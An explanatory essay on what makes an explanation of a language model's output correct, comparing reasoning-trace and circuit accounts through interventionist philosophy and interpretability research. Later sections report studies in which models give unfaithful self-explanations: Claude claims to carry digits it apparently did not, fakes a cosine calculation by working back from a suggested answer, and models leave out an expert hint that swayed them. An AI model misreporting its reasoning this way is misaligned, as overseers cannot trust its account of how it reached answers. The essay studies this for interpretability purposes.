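# What makes an explanation of a model's behaviour the correct one

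## Two explanations of the same answer

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on very large collections of writing, and a chatbot is a language model with further training in how to respond to people. Explaining a model's behaviour means saying why it produced one output and not another. Researchers mainly do this by reading the reasoning the model wrote before it answered, or by examining the numbers it computed along the way. The two methods can lead to quite different explanations of the same short answer, and it is not obvious what would make either explanation correct.

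Even simple addition raises the problem. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) gave three-digit addition problems to GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 and trained to write out its reasoning, commonly called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. In one example, 204 + 443, the model broke 443 into 400, 40 and 3. It wrote 204 + 400 = 604, then 604 + 40 = 644, then 644 + 3 = 647, and gave the user the answer 647.

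One person may explain the answer 647 by pointing to the written steps, in which the model added the hundreds, the tens and the units in turn and reported the last total. This is a trace explanation. Another person may give a circuit explanation, pointing to a few components inside the model that moved the digits to the position where the answer was due and to later components that added them. The circuit explanation here is only a sketch, based on what researchers have found in other models. Kang and colleagues chose sums of this size because they are moderately difficult. The model may be able to do them without writing anything down, so it could have used the written steps to get 647, or it could have reached the answer some other way and written the steps anyway.

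### How a model gets from a question to an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of "camembert", which a model might receive as "cam", "emb" and "ert". The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms in turn. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations. They change from prompt to prompt, while the model's weights, which are set during training, stay the same.

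Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers each contain attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP processes the information at each position separately. Each layer has several attention heads. At a given position, a head computes a weight for each token up to that point and collects a weighted sum of the information stored at those tokens' positions. A head that puts nearly all its weight on "443" therefore copies something about 443 to the current position. The heads and the MLP add their results to a running total. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the state after a layer as the state before it plus the contributions of attention and the MLP. We can therefore ask what a single head added and what would have happened without it.

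The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. *CausalFlip* (2026), which introduces a test of causal judgement for language models, treats the whole output for a prompt x as one sequence z = [s; y], with the reasoning s first and the answer y after it. The probability of the sequence is then a product over its tokens:

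p(z | x) = ∏ₜ p(zₜ | x, z₍<ₜ₎)

Here z₍<ₜ₎ stands for all the output tokens before zₜ. When GPT-OSS-20B generates the answer, the "604", "644" and "647" it has already generated are part of its input, just as the user's question is.

The text s is the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that written steps let a model record partial results and make later computation depend on them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, add that information in a transformer passes from early layers to late ones and can return to the early layers only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. A long enough chain of serial steps must therefore pass through the text at some point, but three small additions may well not be long enough. When the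 model produces its answer, its attention heads can draw on either the trace or the original question.

A circuit is the part of a network that researchers propose is responsible for a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's full computational graph, where the nodes are components such as heads and MLPs and the edges are the flow of information between them. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a capability, using many prompts that call for it, while others trace the model's decision on one prompt. How a model adds is a separate question from why it answered 647 on one occasion, and a circuit that explains the capability in general may not be the one the model used in a given run.

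Published circuits for arithmetic show the detail involved. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes one in Meta's Llama3-8B. Three of its heads help with all four arithmetic operations, and at the last token of the prompt each attends to a single earlier token. The researchers switched off the attention that could have moved information between positions before each head acted. The circuit performed as well as before, so each head was passing on only what its one token contained. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a similar split between attention and later components in a model that does modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. At the equals sign, attention picks out the two numbers, such as 7 and 9, and later components compute the result.

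### Ablation, patching and the choice of a contrast

To find out what a component contributes, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Observing where an attention head attends does not show that the head matters. Millière and Buckner note that researchers can deactivate many heads in trained models without much observable effect on performance.

The simplest change is ablation, which means switching a component off, usually by setting its activations to zero, and running the model again. If the answer goes wrong, the component affected the answer, but how it did so may remain unclear because activations carry many kinds of information at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is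 the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location, and ablation can disrupt any of these.

Patching, which is more selective, replaces an internal activation with the one the model had on another input. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites a chosen set of activations with the saved ones. If the model now leans towards "Paris", those activations carried information about the landmark or its city. To find where the model keeps track of the language, the researcher could instead save activations from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether they are enough to restore it. Copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary for it.

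In both procedures the researcher treats part of the model as a variable, meaning anything that can take at least two values and that one can name as a cause or an effect. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey the candidates, which range from a single neuron (one number in a layer's output) through attention heads to entire layers. All of them lie between the input x and the output, and the usual measure of their importance is the indirect effect:

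IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

In this formula, m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of "647". The component z has the value z₁ in an ordinary run, and "do" means the researcher has set it to z₂ instead.

That definition doesn't restrict variables to the inside of the network. The "644" in the trace could have been "654", and we can make that edit and see whether the model then answers 657. Kang and colleagues made edits of this kind, with mixed results. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025), which defends experiments with prompts as a scientific method, counts changes to the text and changes to internal components as causal interventions at different levels of the system.

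A question about causes also needs to specify what is to be explained, which philosophers call the explanandum. It is best to state this with a contrast. Asking why the model answered 647 rather than 657, for example, is a question about the tens digit. Why it answered "647" rather than a paragraph of working is a different question, and most of the explanation is that Kang and colleagues instructed it to output only the sum.

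Patching tests how differences between two runs affect the output. Suppose a researcher takes activations from a run on 204 + 453, whose sum is 657, and pastes them into a run on 204 + 443. The experiment can reveal components that respond to the difference between 4 and 5 in the tens place, but it will tend to miss components that do the same thing in both runs, such as any that make the output a number. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point with prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden as leaders of their countries. Patching between these prompts finds the components that distinguish the two people and misses those that make the answer a country.

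### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can sound right and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how closely it matches the process that produced the output. They credit the terms to earlier work, but later researchers use their version of the distinction. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) applies faithfulness to reasoning traces, defining it as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the reasoning mechanisms the model used.

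Addition is a clear case in which two explanations of the same answer differ. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found parallel pathways. One estimated the sum as somewhere near 92, another computed from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum must end in 5, and together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is a correct way to add the numbers, but it doesn't match the pathways the researchers found. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people write, but had to find its own way of doing the arithmetic.

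Claude gave its explanation after the answer, too late to have influenced it. GPT-OSS-20B wrote its steps for 204 + 443 before giving the answer, so they could have been among the causes of 647, but the order alone doesn't show that they were. Kang and colleagues compare this to a person who has to show the working for 4 + 7. The person may simply remember that the answer is 11 and then write out steps that lead there. Those steps would be a good reason to believe the answer even though they had no part in producing it.

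Jacovi and Goldberg thought it was dangerous to confuse how convincing an explanation is with how faithful it is. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning that never took place. They also argued that human opinion cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided.

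However, they proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, rather than judging it simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will depart from what the model does, and a strict standard would eventually fail every explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the idea that faithfulness comes in degrees.

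### What would make one of them correct

Suppose tests support both explanations of 647. One researcher changes "644" to "654" in the trace, and the model answers 657. Another leaves the trace alone, patches a few attention heads, and also gets 657. Each has found something that affects the answer. They may have found the same process, because a head at the answer position could be copying the total from the end of the trace, which would make the head part of how the trace affects the answer. Or there may be two routes to 647, one through the written steps and one directly from the numbers in the question.

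Faithfulness alone is not enough to choose between explanations. Judging it requires comparing an explanation with the model's reasoning process, and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves asked what such a process is and how to compare two of them. Three additions in decimal notation and a long series of operations on activations might be rival accounts, or one account at two levels of detail. If both pass a causal test, what would make one of them correct, or at least better than the other? Such tests might identify the right level of description, or they might only eliminate false explanations and leave several true ones.

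People already depend on both kinds of explanation. They read traces to check models for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues recommend this practice with reservations, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes it as newly in doubt because recent models can do more without writing their reasoning down. According to Barez and colleagues, people study circuits in the hope of evaluating, predicting and controlling what a model will do.

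## Explanation as knowing what would have changed the outcome

Researchers who edit a trace or patch an attention head change one thing and see whether the answer changes. The philosopher James Woodward built a general account of explanation, called interventionism, around the same procedure. On his account, explaining an outcome means showing what it depended on. It depended on some factor if changing that factor in the right way would have changed the outcome. Woodward had sciences such as physics, biology and economics in mind. Millière and Buckner apply his account to neural networks and argue that we have to intervene on a network to find out how it works.

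### Why what-if questions matter

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, uses a textbook case, the electric field around a long, straight wire with charge spread evenly along it. Physicists derive the strength of the field, E, from Coulomb's law:

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

Here λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. On an older view, this derivation explains the field because it starts from a law of nature and so shows that we should have expected the field. Woodward thought it explains the field because it shows what the field would have been if things had been different. For example, the field would have been twice as strong with twice the charge, or half as strong at twice the distance. The same method gives the field for a wire bent into a circle or a coil, and it shows that some things make no difference, such as whether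 the wire is copper or iron. Woodward calls the questions that such a derivation answers "what if things had been different" questions, and he holds that answering a range of them is both necessary and sufficient for explaining something.

We can sometimes deduce an outcome from a true generalisation without learning what would have changed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so we can deduce that he won't. But the pills don't explain the outcome, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

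Correlations fall short for a similar reason. When atmospheric pressure drops, the reading on a barometer falls and a storm may follow, so the reading is a good guide to the weather. Moving the dial by hand has no effect on the weather at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* expresses the difference in terms of probability. If B is the barometer reading and S is whether a storm occurs, then:

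P(S | B = b) ≠ P(S)

P(S | do(B = b)) = P(S)

Observing the reading b gives us a reason to revise the probability of a storm, but setting the reading to b does not change that probability.

A question could separately produce a model's reasoning trace and its answer, just as a drop in air pressure both lowers a barometer's reading and brings a storm. The trace and the answer would then nearly always agree, but changing the trace would not change the answer. Their agreement therefore can't show that the written steps explain the answer.

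### Causes and interventions

Woodward's minimal condition for causation rests on the same idea. As Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, formulates it, X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y in some background circumstances. In symbols, X causes Y if and only if there are circumstances B and two values of X, x₁ and x₂, for which

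Y(do(X = x₁), B) ≠ Y(do(X = x₂), B)

The word "some" makes this very permissive. One intervention that works in one set of circumstances is enough to make X a cause of Y. By the same token, one experiment in which nothing happens doesn't show that X is not a cause, since a different change, or the same change in other circumstances, might have had an effect. (In a network, for instance, another component may take over when a researcher switches one off.)

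In *Making Things Happen* (2003), quoted in Gijsbers's *Explanation and determination* (2011), Woodward adds that an intervention may change the probability distribution of Y rather than Y itself. This matters for language models because they usually pick their words with some randomness. An edit that cut the probability of "647" from 99% to 60% would reveal a cause even if the model happened to answer 647 again.

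The other refinement is that X is a direct cause of Y only relative to a chosen set of variables. X is a direct cause if changing it changes Y while we hold every other variable in the set fixed at some value. Suppose we change the "604" in the trace to "614" and let the model rewrite the rest. It may then write 654 and 657 and answer 657. If we make the same change but hold the later steps at 644 and 647, the answer may well stay the same. The written 604 would then be a cause of the answer, but only through the later steps.

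The choice of variables can decide whether there seems to be a causal link. In an example from Gijsbers, sending money to a poor country helps it to develop but also increases corruption, which holds development back. If the two effects cancel exactly, someone who looks only at money and development will find no causal link, but someone who also includes corruption and holds it fixed will find one. Two researchers who divide a network into different variables could likewise disagree about what causes its behaviour without either making an experimental mistake.

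All of this depends on what counts as an intervention. In the 2003 definition, as Gijsbers quotes it, a variable I can serve to intervene on X with respect to Y only if it meets four conditions:

1. I causes X.
2. I works as a switch. At certain values of I, X stops depending on its other causes and depends only on I.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that lies on a path bypassing X.

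An intervention on X then takes place when I has a value that actually causes the value of X.

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, motivates conditions like these with a drug trial. Doctors want to know whether a drug leads to recovery, and they decide which patients receive it. If they give it to the healthier patients, their decision is correlated with another cause of recovery. If patients find out which group they are in, those on the drug may become more hopeful and recover for that reason, in which case the decision affects recovery by a path that bypasses the drug. Either way, a difference between the groups would not show that the drug works. But if the drug works by killing a bacterium, the correlation between the doctors' decision and the bacterium's death is not a problem, because that death is a step on the path from the drug to recovery.

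Woodward returns to the barometer to show how to cut a variable off from its usual causes. A researcher could choose readings with a random number generator and drive a nail through the dial to hold it at each one. The reading would no longer depend on atmospheric pressure, and we would expect its correlation with storms to disappear.

A researcher who replaces "644" with "654" in a model's trace cuts that step off from whatever normally produces it. The question still asks for 204 + 443, so any change in the answer must come through the edited text. Changing the question to 204 + 453 would also get the model to write 654, but this is not an intervention on the written step, because the question can affect the answer by other paths. Patching can go wrong in a similar way. If the claim is about the tens digit and the researcher overwrites a layer's entire state, the answer might change because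 of something else that state encoded.

A researcher can run the same model on the same prompt with and without an edit, and can also fix the program's random choices. Drug trials compare groups instead because, as Woodward points out, nobody can both give the same person a drug and withhold it.

Some philosophers object that the definition is circular, since to intervene on something is already to cause it to change. Woodward agrees that he has not defined causation in non-causal terms, but replies that we can use what we know about other causal relationships to check whether something is an intervention on X with respect to Y, without already knowing whether X causes Y. Gijsbers reports that Henk de Regt thought this reply worked for a theory of how to test causal claims but not for a theory of what they mean. We mainly need a theory of testing to assess explanations of a model's answer,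 so the objection does little to weaken the account for that purpose.

### A digit that the model does not use

Researchers often study networks with probes, which are separate classifiers trained to predict some feature of the input from the network's activations. If a probe can identify the tens digit of 443 as 4 from the activations in a middle layer, with almost perfect accuracy, it is natural to conclude that the model uses the digit there to work out the sum.

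But the conclusion doesn't follow. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right equipment, someone might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but this wouldn't show that the pond represented the word. Similarly, the digit may leave a trace in the activations simply because it was in the prompt, even if nothing later in the network uses that trace. Since the digit also affects the answer, what the probe detects will correlate with the answer, just as the barometer correlates with the storm.

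To find out, the researcher can alter the activations so that the probe detects a 5 instead of a 4, while leaving the question and everything else in that layer alone. If the model now answers 657, it was using the digit. If it still answers 647, the digit stored in those activations made no difference in that run, however accurate the probe is. According to Millière and Buckner, most philosophers require three things before they will say that a pattern of activation represents a feature: the pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task, and it must be possible for the model to misrepresent the feature. Standard probing gives evidence only that the information is present.

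### What an explanation of one answer contains

Explaining a particular event takes more than a list of causes. In Woodward's 2003 definition, an explanation of why Y has the value y has two parts, a generalisation G about how changes in X are related to changes in Y, and a statement that X has the value x. The explanation is minimally adequate if it meets these conditions:

1. Both parts, and the statement that Y = y, are at least approximately true.
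2. According to G, Y takes the value y when an intervention sets X to x.
3. Some intervention would change X from x to another value x′, and G correctly gives the new value y′ that Y would take, where y′ ≠ y.

Franklin-Hall illustrates this with Andrew, who, like about a quarter of people, sneezes in direct sunlight. The explanation of his latest sneeze is that he was in direct sunlight and that sunlight makes a difference to whether he sneezes.

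Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, write explanations as short arguments, in which an equation and the actual values of the variables lead to the outcome. For the addition problem, with X₁ and X₂ as the numbers in the prompt and Y as the model's answer, such an argument would be:

X₁ = 204 and X₂ = 443

Y = X₁ + X₂

Therefore Y = 647

The equation here is a claim about the model, not about arithmetic, and it would be false of a model that always answered 647. To check it, we need to change the question to one for which the equation predicts a different answer. Changing it to 203 + 444 wouldn't help, because the total is still 647, but if the equation is true of the model, the model should answer 657 to 204 + 453.

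The equation doesn't have to be a law of nature or hold without exception. Hitchcock and Woodward consider an equation that relates a plant's height to the amounts of water and fertiliser it receives. They count the equation as explanatory, though shallow, even though it may be only roughly right for this plant over a modest range and quite wrong outside it. So the explanation of 647 can still hold if the model gets harder sums wrong. Once an explanation meets the minimum, how good it is depends partly on how widely the dependence holds, which Woodward calls its invariance.

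Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, distinguishes two ways a causal explanation can fall short. It can be false, asserting a dependence that doesn't exist, or it can omit a real one. Claude's statement that it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 looks false in this sense, since Lindsey and colleagues found pathways that worked differently. The short argument above may be true, but if the answer 647 also depended on the "644" in the trace, the argument omits that dependence.

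Although truth is all or nothing, two true explanations can differ in how much they leave out. This helps to make sense of Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal that faithfulness comes in degrees. The trace explanation and the circuit explanation of 647, for example, could both be true and incomplete.

The two failings also call for different tests. One experiment can refute the claim that changing "644" to "654" in this trace would make the model answer 657. Finding an omission is harder, because the researcher first has to think of the missing variable.

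### Parts and their organisation

Many philosophers of biology and neuroscience hold that we explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism responsible for it. A mechanistic explanation, as Millière and Buckner define it, identifies the parts of a mechanism, how they affect one another and how their organisation gives rise to the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on causal explanation gives the example of a randomised trial that establishes that a drug causes recovery. The trial answers a what-if question but does not show how the drug acts in the body. Circuits appeal to researchers because they could reveal how a network produces its behaviour.

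Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, argue that we don't have to choose between these views, because an apparent disagreement between them often comes from confusing two questions. In their example, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its temperature. It helps to explain why the balloon popped, because we can use it to calculate how the volume would have differed if Anna had heated the gas less. This is an etiological explanation, one that cites the earlier causes of an event. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the gas law only restates the fact more precisely. To answer that question, we need a constitutive explanation, which cites the parts of a system and how they work together. Here, the parts are the molecules of the gas.

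The equation Y = X₁ + X₂ is like the gas law. It helps to explain why the model answered 647 on one occasion, but it does not explain how the model is able to add. A circuit can be relevant to both questions. Its attention heads act between the prompt and the answer, so they are possible causes of the answer, and they are also parts of the system that does the adding. A trace explanation and a circuit explanation that seem to conflict may therefore be meant to explain different things.

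Siegel and Craver's case is strong for mechanists who already use Woodward's criterion to decide what is causally relevant, such as Craver himself, David Kaplan and Stuart Glennan. Other mechanists have dismissed claims about interventions as mere descriptions of inputs and outputs. Woodward's *Mechanistic Explanation* builds an account of mechanisms from interventionist ideas.

However, Siegel and Craver also think that interventionism is incomplete, because a statement about interventions can be true without explaining anything about a mechanism. For example, a brain region may become active when people complete a memory from a partial cue, but be downstream of the mechanism and contribute nothing to it. Stimulating a region may produce a memory only because the activity spreads to neighbouring regions. Removing a region may destroy the ability to complete memories only because the operation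 causes swelling nearby. The swelling case is arguably a failed intervention, since the operation affects memory by a path that bypasses the region, but the other two cases are harder for an interventionist to dismiss. A network could easily contain a head that becomes active whenever the model adds, but has no effect on later computation. It would be true that giving the model a sum activates the head, but this would explain nothing about how the model adds.

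### The many causes of 647

The prompt was a cause of this single answer, because a model that adds correctly would have answered 657 if the prompt had contained 453 instead of 443. The written step was also a cause if changing "644" to "654" in the trace leads to 657. The edit doesn't have to work in an ordinary run. The minimal condition requires it to work only in some circumstances, so it would be enough if it worked when a researcher had blocked the model's attention to the original question, leaving it only the trace to use.

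An attention head that carries information about the tens digit also meets the condition if patching in its activation from a run on 204 + 453 raises the probability of 657. This holds whether the head gets the digit from the question or from the trace.

The training data qualify too. If OpenAI had trained the model on text in which every sum was too high by ten, it would very probably have answered 657. Nobody has to run this experiment, because Woodward requires only that the intervention be possible in principle. But he also requires an intervention to change the value of a variable for the same individual. He doubts, for example, that we have any coherent idea of changing a raven into a trout. If a model is its trained weights, other data would have produced a different model instead of changing this one. We can avoid this problem by taking the individual to be the untrained network,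 which could have received either set of data, or by imagining that the finished model is trained further on false sums.

Many other things also meet the condition, and even an absence can be a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on manipulability gives the example of a plant that dies because a gardener failed to water it. So one cause of the answer "647" is that nobody told the model to write its answer in words. If we ask why the model answered 647 rather than 657, that absence is no longer a cause, but the prompt, the written step, the head and the training data still are, because changing any of them could turn the 4 in the tens place into a 5.

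Franklin-Hall concludes that any event has a very large number of minimally adequate explanations. A car crash may depend on both the wet road and the driver's anger, and citing either one is enough. Meeting the minimal condition therefore can't show whether the trace explanation of 647 is better than the circuit explanation. Woodward never meant the condition to settle such choices, and he compares explanations that meet it by further standards, including invariance and proportionality. Proportionality concerns how well the detail in a cause fits the differences that matter to its effect.

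## What it means for two explanations to be at different levels

People use "level" for several relations between explanations, and only some of them could hold between a trace and a circuit. Franklin-Hall separates four, mostly with examples about cars. The claim that the trace and circuit explanations of 647 don't compete because they are at different levels therefore depends on which relation is meant. The trace looks like a high-level account of what the circuit does in detail, because it is in words and decimal numbers while the circuit explanation is in attention heads and activations.

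### Four ways for explanations to differ

Two explanations may cite causes that can vary independently. In Franklin-Hall's car crash example, the road could have been wet or dry and the driver angry or serene. All four combinations are possible, so she calls the two variables distinct. The two numbers in the addition problem are also distinct, and neither is at a higher level than the other. We could change 204 to 214 without changing 443, or change 443 to 453 without changing 204, and a model that adds correctly would answer 657 in either case.

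Explanations can also cite earlier and later causes in one chain. An argument at home might have made the driver angry, and the anger might then have led to the crash. In the trace, the model wrote "604", then "644", then "647". An explanation that cites the 604 and one that cites the 644 refer to different points in the same sequence.

Two explanations can also describe the same cause more or less finely. Suppose the car took a bend at 50 mph. One explanation of the crash cites that exact speed, and another cites only that the car was going faster than 30 mph. These variables can't vary independently, because a car travelling at 50 mph is necessarily travelling faster than 30. They differ only in grain, which is how finely a variable divides up the possible states of a system. In a language model, the exact numbers that an attention head computes and the digit they encode are likewise fine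 and coarse descriptions of one cause. It would be a mistake to ask which of them really produced the answer, as if they were separate causes.

Finally, one explanation may treat a system as a black box while another describes what happens inside it. We can explain a car's acceleration by saying that the driver pressed the pedal, or we can add a description of the engine's parts and how they affect one another. The second explanation adds variables between the pedal and the acceleration, whereas a more exact speed is still a single cause. The equation Y = X₁ + X₂ is a black-box account of how the model answers sums, while a circuit describes the steps between the inputs and the answer.

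In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward doubts that any single account captures everything people mean by "level". In one sense, parts are at a lower level than the wholes they make up. In another, variables are at different levels if we can explain one while ignoring most of the detail in the other. We can do this when the fine details make no further difference to the outcome once we fix the coarse variables, which is called conditional irrelevance. Chemists, for instance, can ignore nearly everything that happens inside an atomic nucleus once they know its mass and charge. In a third sense, levels differ when it is too hard in practice to calculate what happens at one from what happens at the other.

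Two things can be at the same level in one of these senses but not in another. Electrons and nuclei are both parts of molecules, but chemists need to know much more about what the electrons are doing than about what the nuclei are doing. Similarly, an attention head is part of a model, but we can't infer from this whether the exact numbers it computes matter to the answer.

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed another scheme in 1982, for any system that processes information. His computational level concerns what the system computes, his algorithmic level the steps and representations it uses, and his implementation level the physical parts that carry them out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the scheme to a model's function, the solutions it seems to find, and the weights and units that realise them. Traces and circuits can both support claims about the algorithm,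 so Marr's scheme does not assign them to separate levels. If one person says that a model adds column by column and another says that it estimates the total and works out the last digit separately, they are making rival claims at the same level. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* classifies explanations of these systems not only by level of organisation but also by mode of analysis, the period of time they cover and how widely they generalise.

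### The written steps as causes

The tokens in a trace are causes in the same chain of events as the activations, not a coarser description of them. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The obvious strategy is to write down intermediate results, since nothing else survives the reset. Likewise, only the text passes from one of the model's steps to the next. In practice, models store some earlier activations to save time, but Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute these exactly from the tokens, so the store adds no information.

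Later computation can therefore use the written "644". In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), for example, researchers replaced intermediate results with random values, and the models continued from those values. The written "644" and the activations of a head that reads it are distinct variables in Franklin-Hall's sense. A researcher could change the token to "654" and then patch the head to keep its activations unchanged. The token and the head are earlier and later causes, not high-level and low-level descriptions of the same cause.

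A circuit usually covers a much shorter stretch of this process than a trace. Lindsey and colleagues explain one output token at a time and take all the text before it as given. A circuit for the final 647 would explain only that step. It might show a head copying "647" from the end of the trace, which could be entirely correct without explaining how 647 got there. Researchers would need further circuits for the tokens in the trace to explain that. The circuits and the written tokens would then be successive steps in a single explanation.

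### The written steps as a report

People usually read a trace as a report of how the model reasoned. A report of hidden computation can be false even if the tokens that make it up are genuine causes. Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Starting from C₀ = 1, a formula gives each number in terms of the earlier ones:

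Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

A program that computes 42 in this way needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, but those numbers don't show how the program combined them. The list may also be incomplete, since a program could compute two numbers at each step and write down only the second. The written numbers may also differ from the ones the program uses. A program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back, which would produce 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. A reader would take the 24 to mean 24, but the program would use it as 14.

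Even a true reasoning trace would be coarse, because each token takes a lot of computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) discusses the view that a trace is at best a selective summary of what happens inside the model. Asked for the square root of 144, a model might at the same time recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a procedure for finding square roots and match the problem to similar ones from its training. A trace that gave only the procedure would be true but would omit the other two causes. The same trace would be false if the model had used only its memory of 12 × 12.

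*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that is part of the computation from rationalisation, where the model already has an answer and the written steps play no part in producing it. But a step can be part of the computation and still misrepresent where it came from. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. The model can't compute that cosine directly. The prompt said that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4.

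Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. The researchers found that it had started from the suggested answer, 4, and divided by 5. When they suppressed the internal features involved, the model became less likely to write 0.8. The written step is false as a report of calculating a cosine, but the 0.8 could still help cause the final answer of 4, because the model can read it when it multiplies by 5.

### Explanations that come after the answer

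Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 came after the answer, so it can't have caused the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that a model produces such an explanation in a separate computation, with the answer already in its input. The explanation might affect what the model writes next, but it can only describe, accurately or inaccurately, how the model reached the answer.

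To find out how Claude did the sum, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that approximates Claude's MLP layers with 30 million features, internal units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced how the features affected one another in producing the answer, then tested this account by changing features in Claude itself. To see what the addition features responded to, they recorded the features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

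The rough-size path and the last-digit path for 36 + 59 each had several steps. On the rough-size path, a feature for adding something near 57 fed into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which led to one for a sum near 92. On the last-digit path, a feature for a number ending in 9 fed into one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. This second feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and it led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

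The same table entry was also active in text unrelated to arithmetic exercises. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Claude predict the year 1995, since the volumes are counted from 1959. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the entry to work out a last digit, and that the entry doesn't merely accompany the right answer.

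Lindsey and colleagues first asked Claude for the sum in one word, and later in that conversation Claude claimed to have carried the 1. They also traced how Claude produced the answer 95 in that conversation, and found the same features as before.

Part of Claude's explanation fits what the researchers found, since Claude did combine the 6 and the 9, but it is doubtful that Claude carried a 1. If it had, its estimate of the total should have depended on the last digits, but the rough-size path stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed the features for either last digit. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer to 98, which doesn't by itself rule out carrying, because adding column by column also gives 98 for 39 + 59. Replacing the table entry for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2 would be a better test. A model that carried would then have nothing to carry and would answer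 83, whereas a model that combined a total near 92 with a last digit of 3 would answer 93.

The method's replacement model only approximates Claude, and it takes Claude's attention patterns as given instead of explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude could be doing some carrying that their method missed, but the evidence they report favours the parallel paths.

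Self-reports can also omit a cause that researchers introduced themselves. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested gave the expert's opinion as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

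The expert's opinion may still have influenced how the models produced their explanations. A model might use the information without mentioning it, and Eftekharizadeh's experiments on activations left that possibility open. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) asks whether training could make such reports accurate. Accurate reports would be more useful, but they still wouldn't cause the answers they explain.

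### Whether the most detailed explanation always wins

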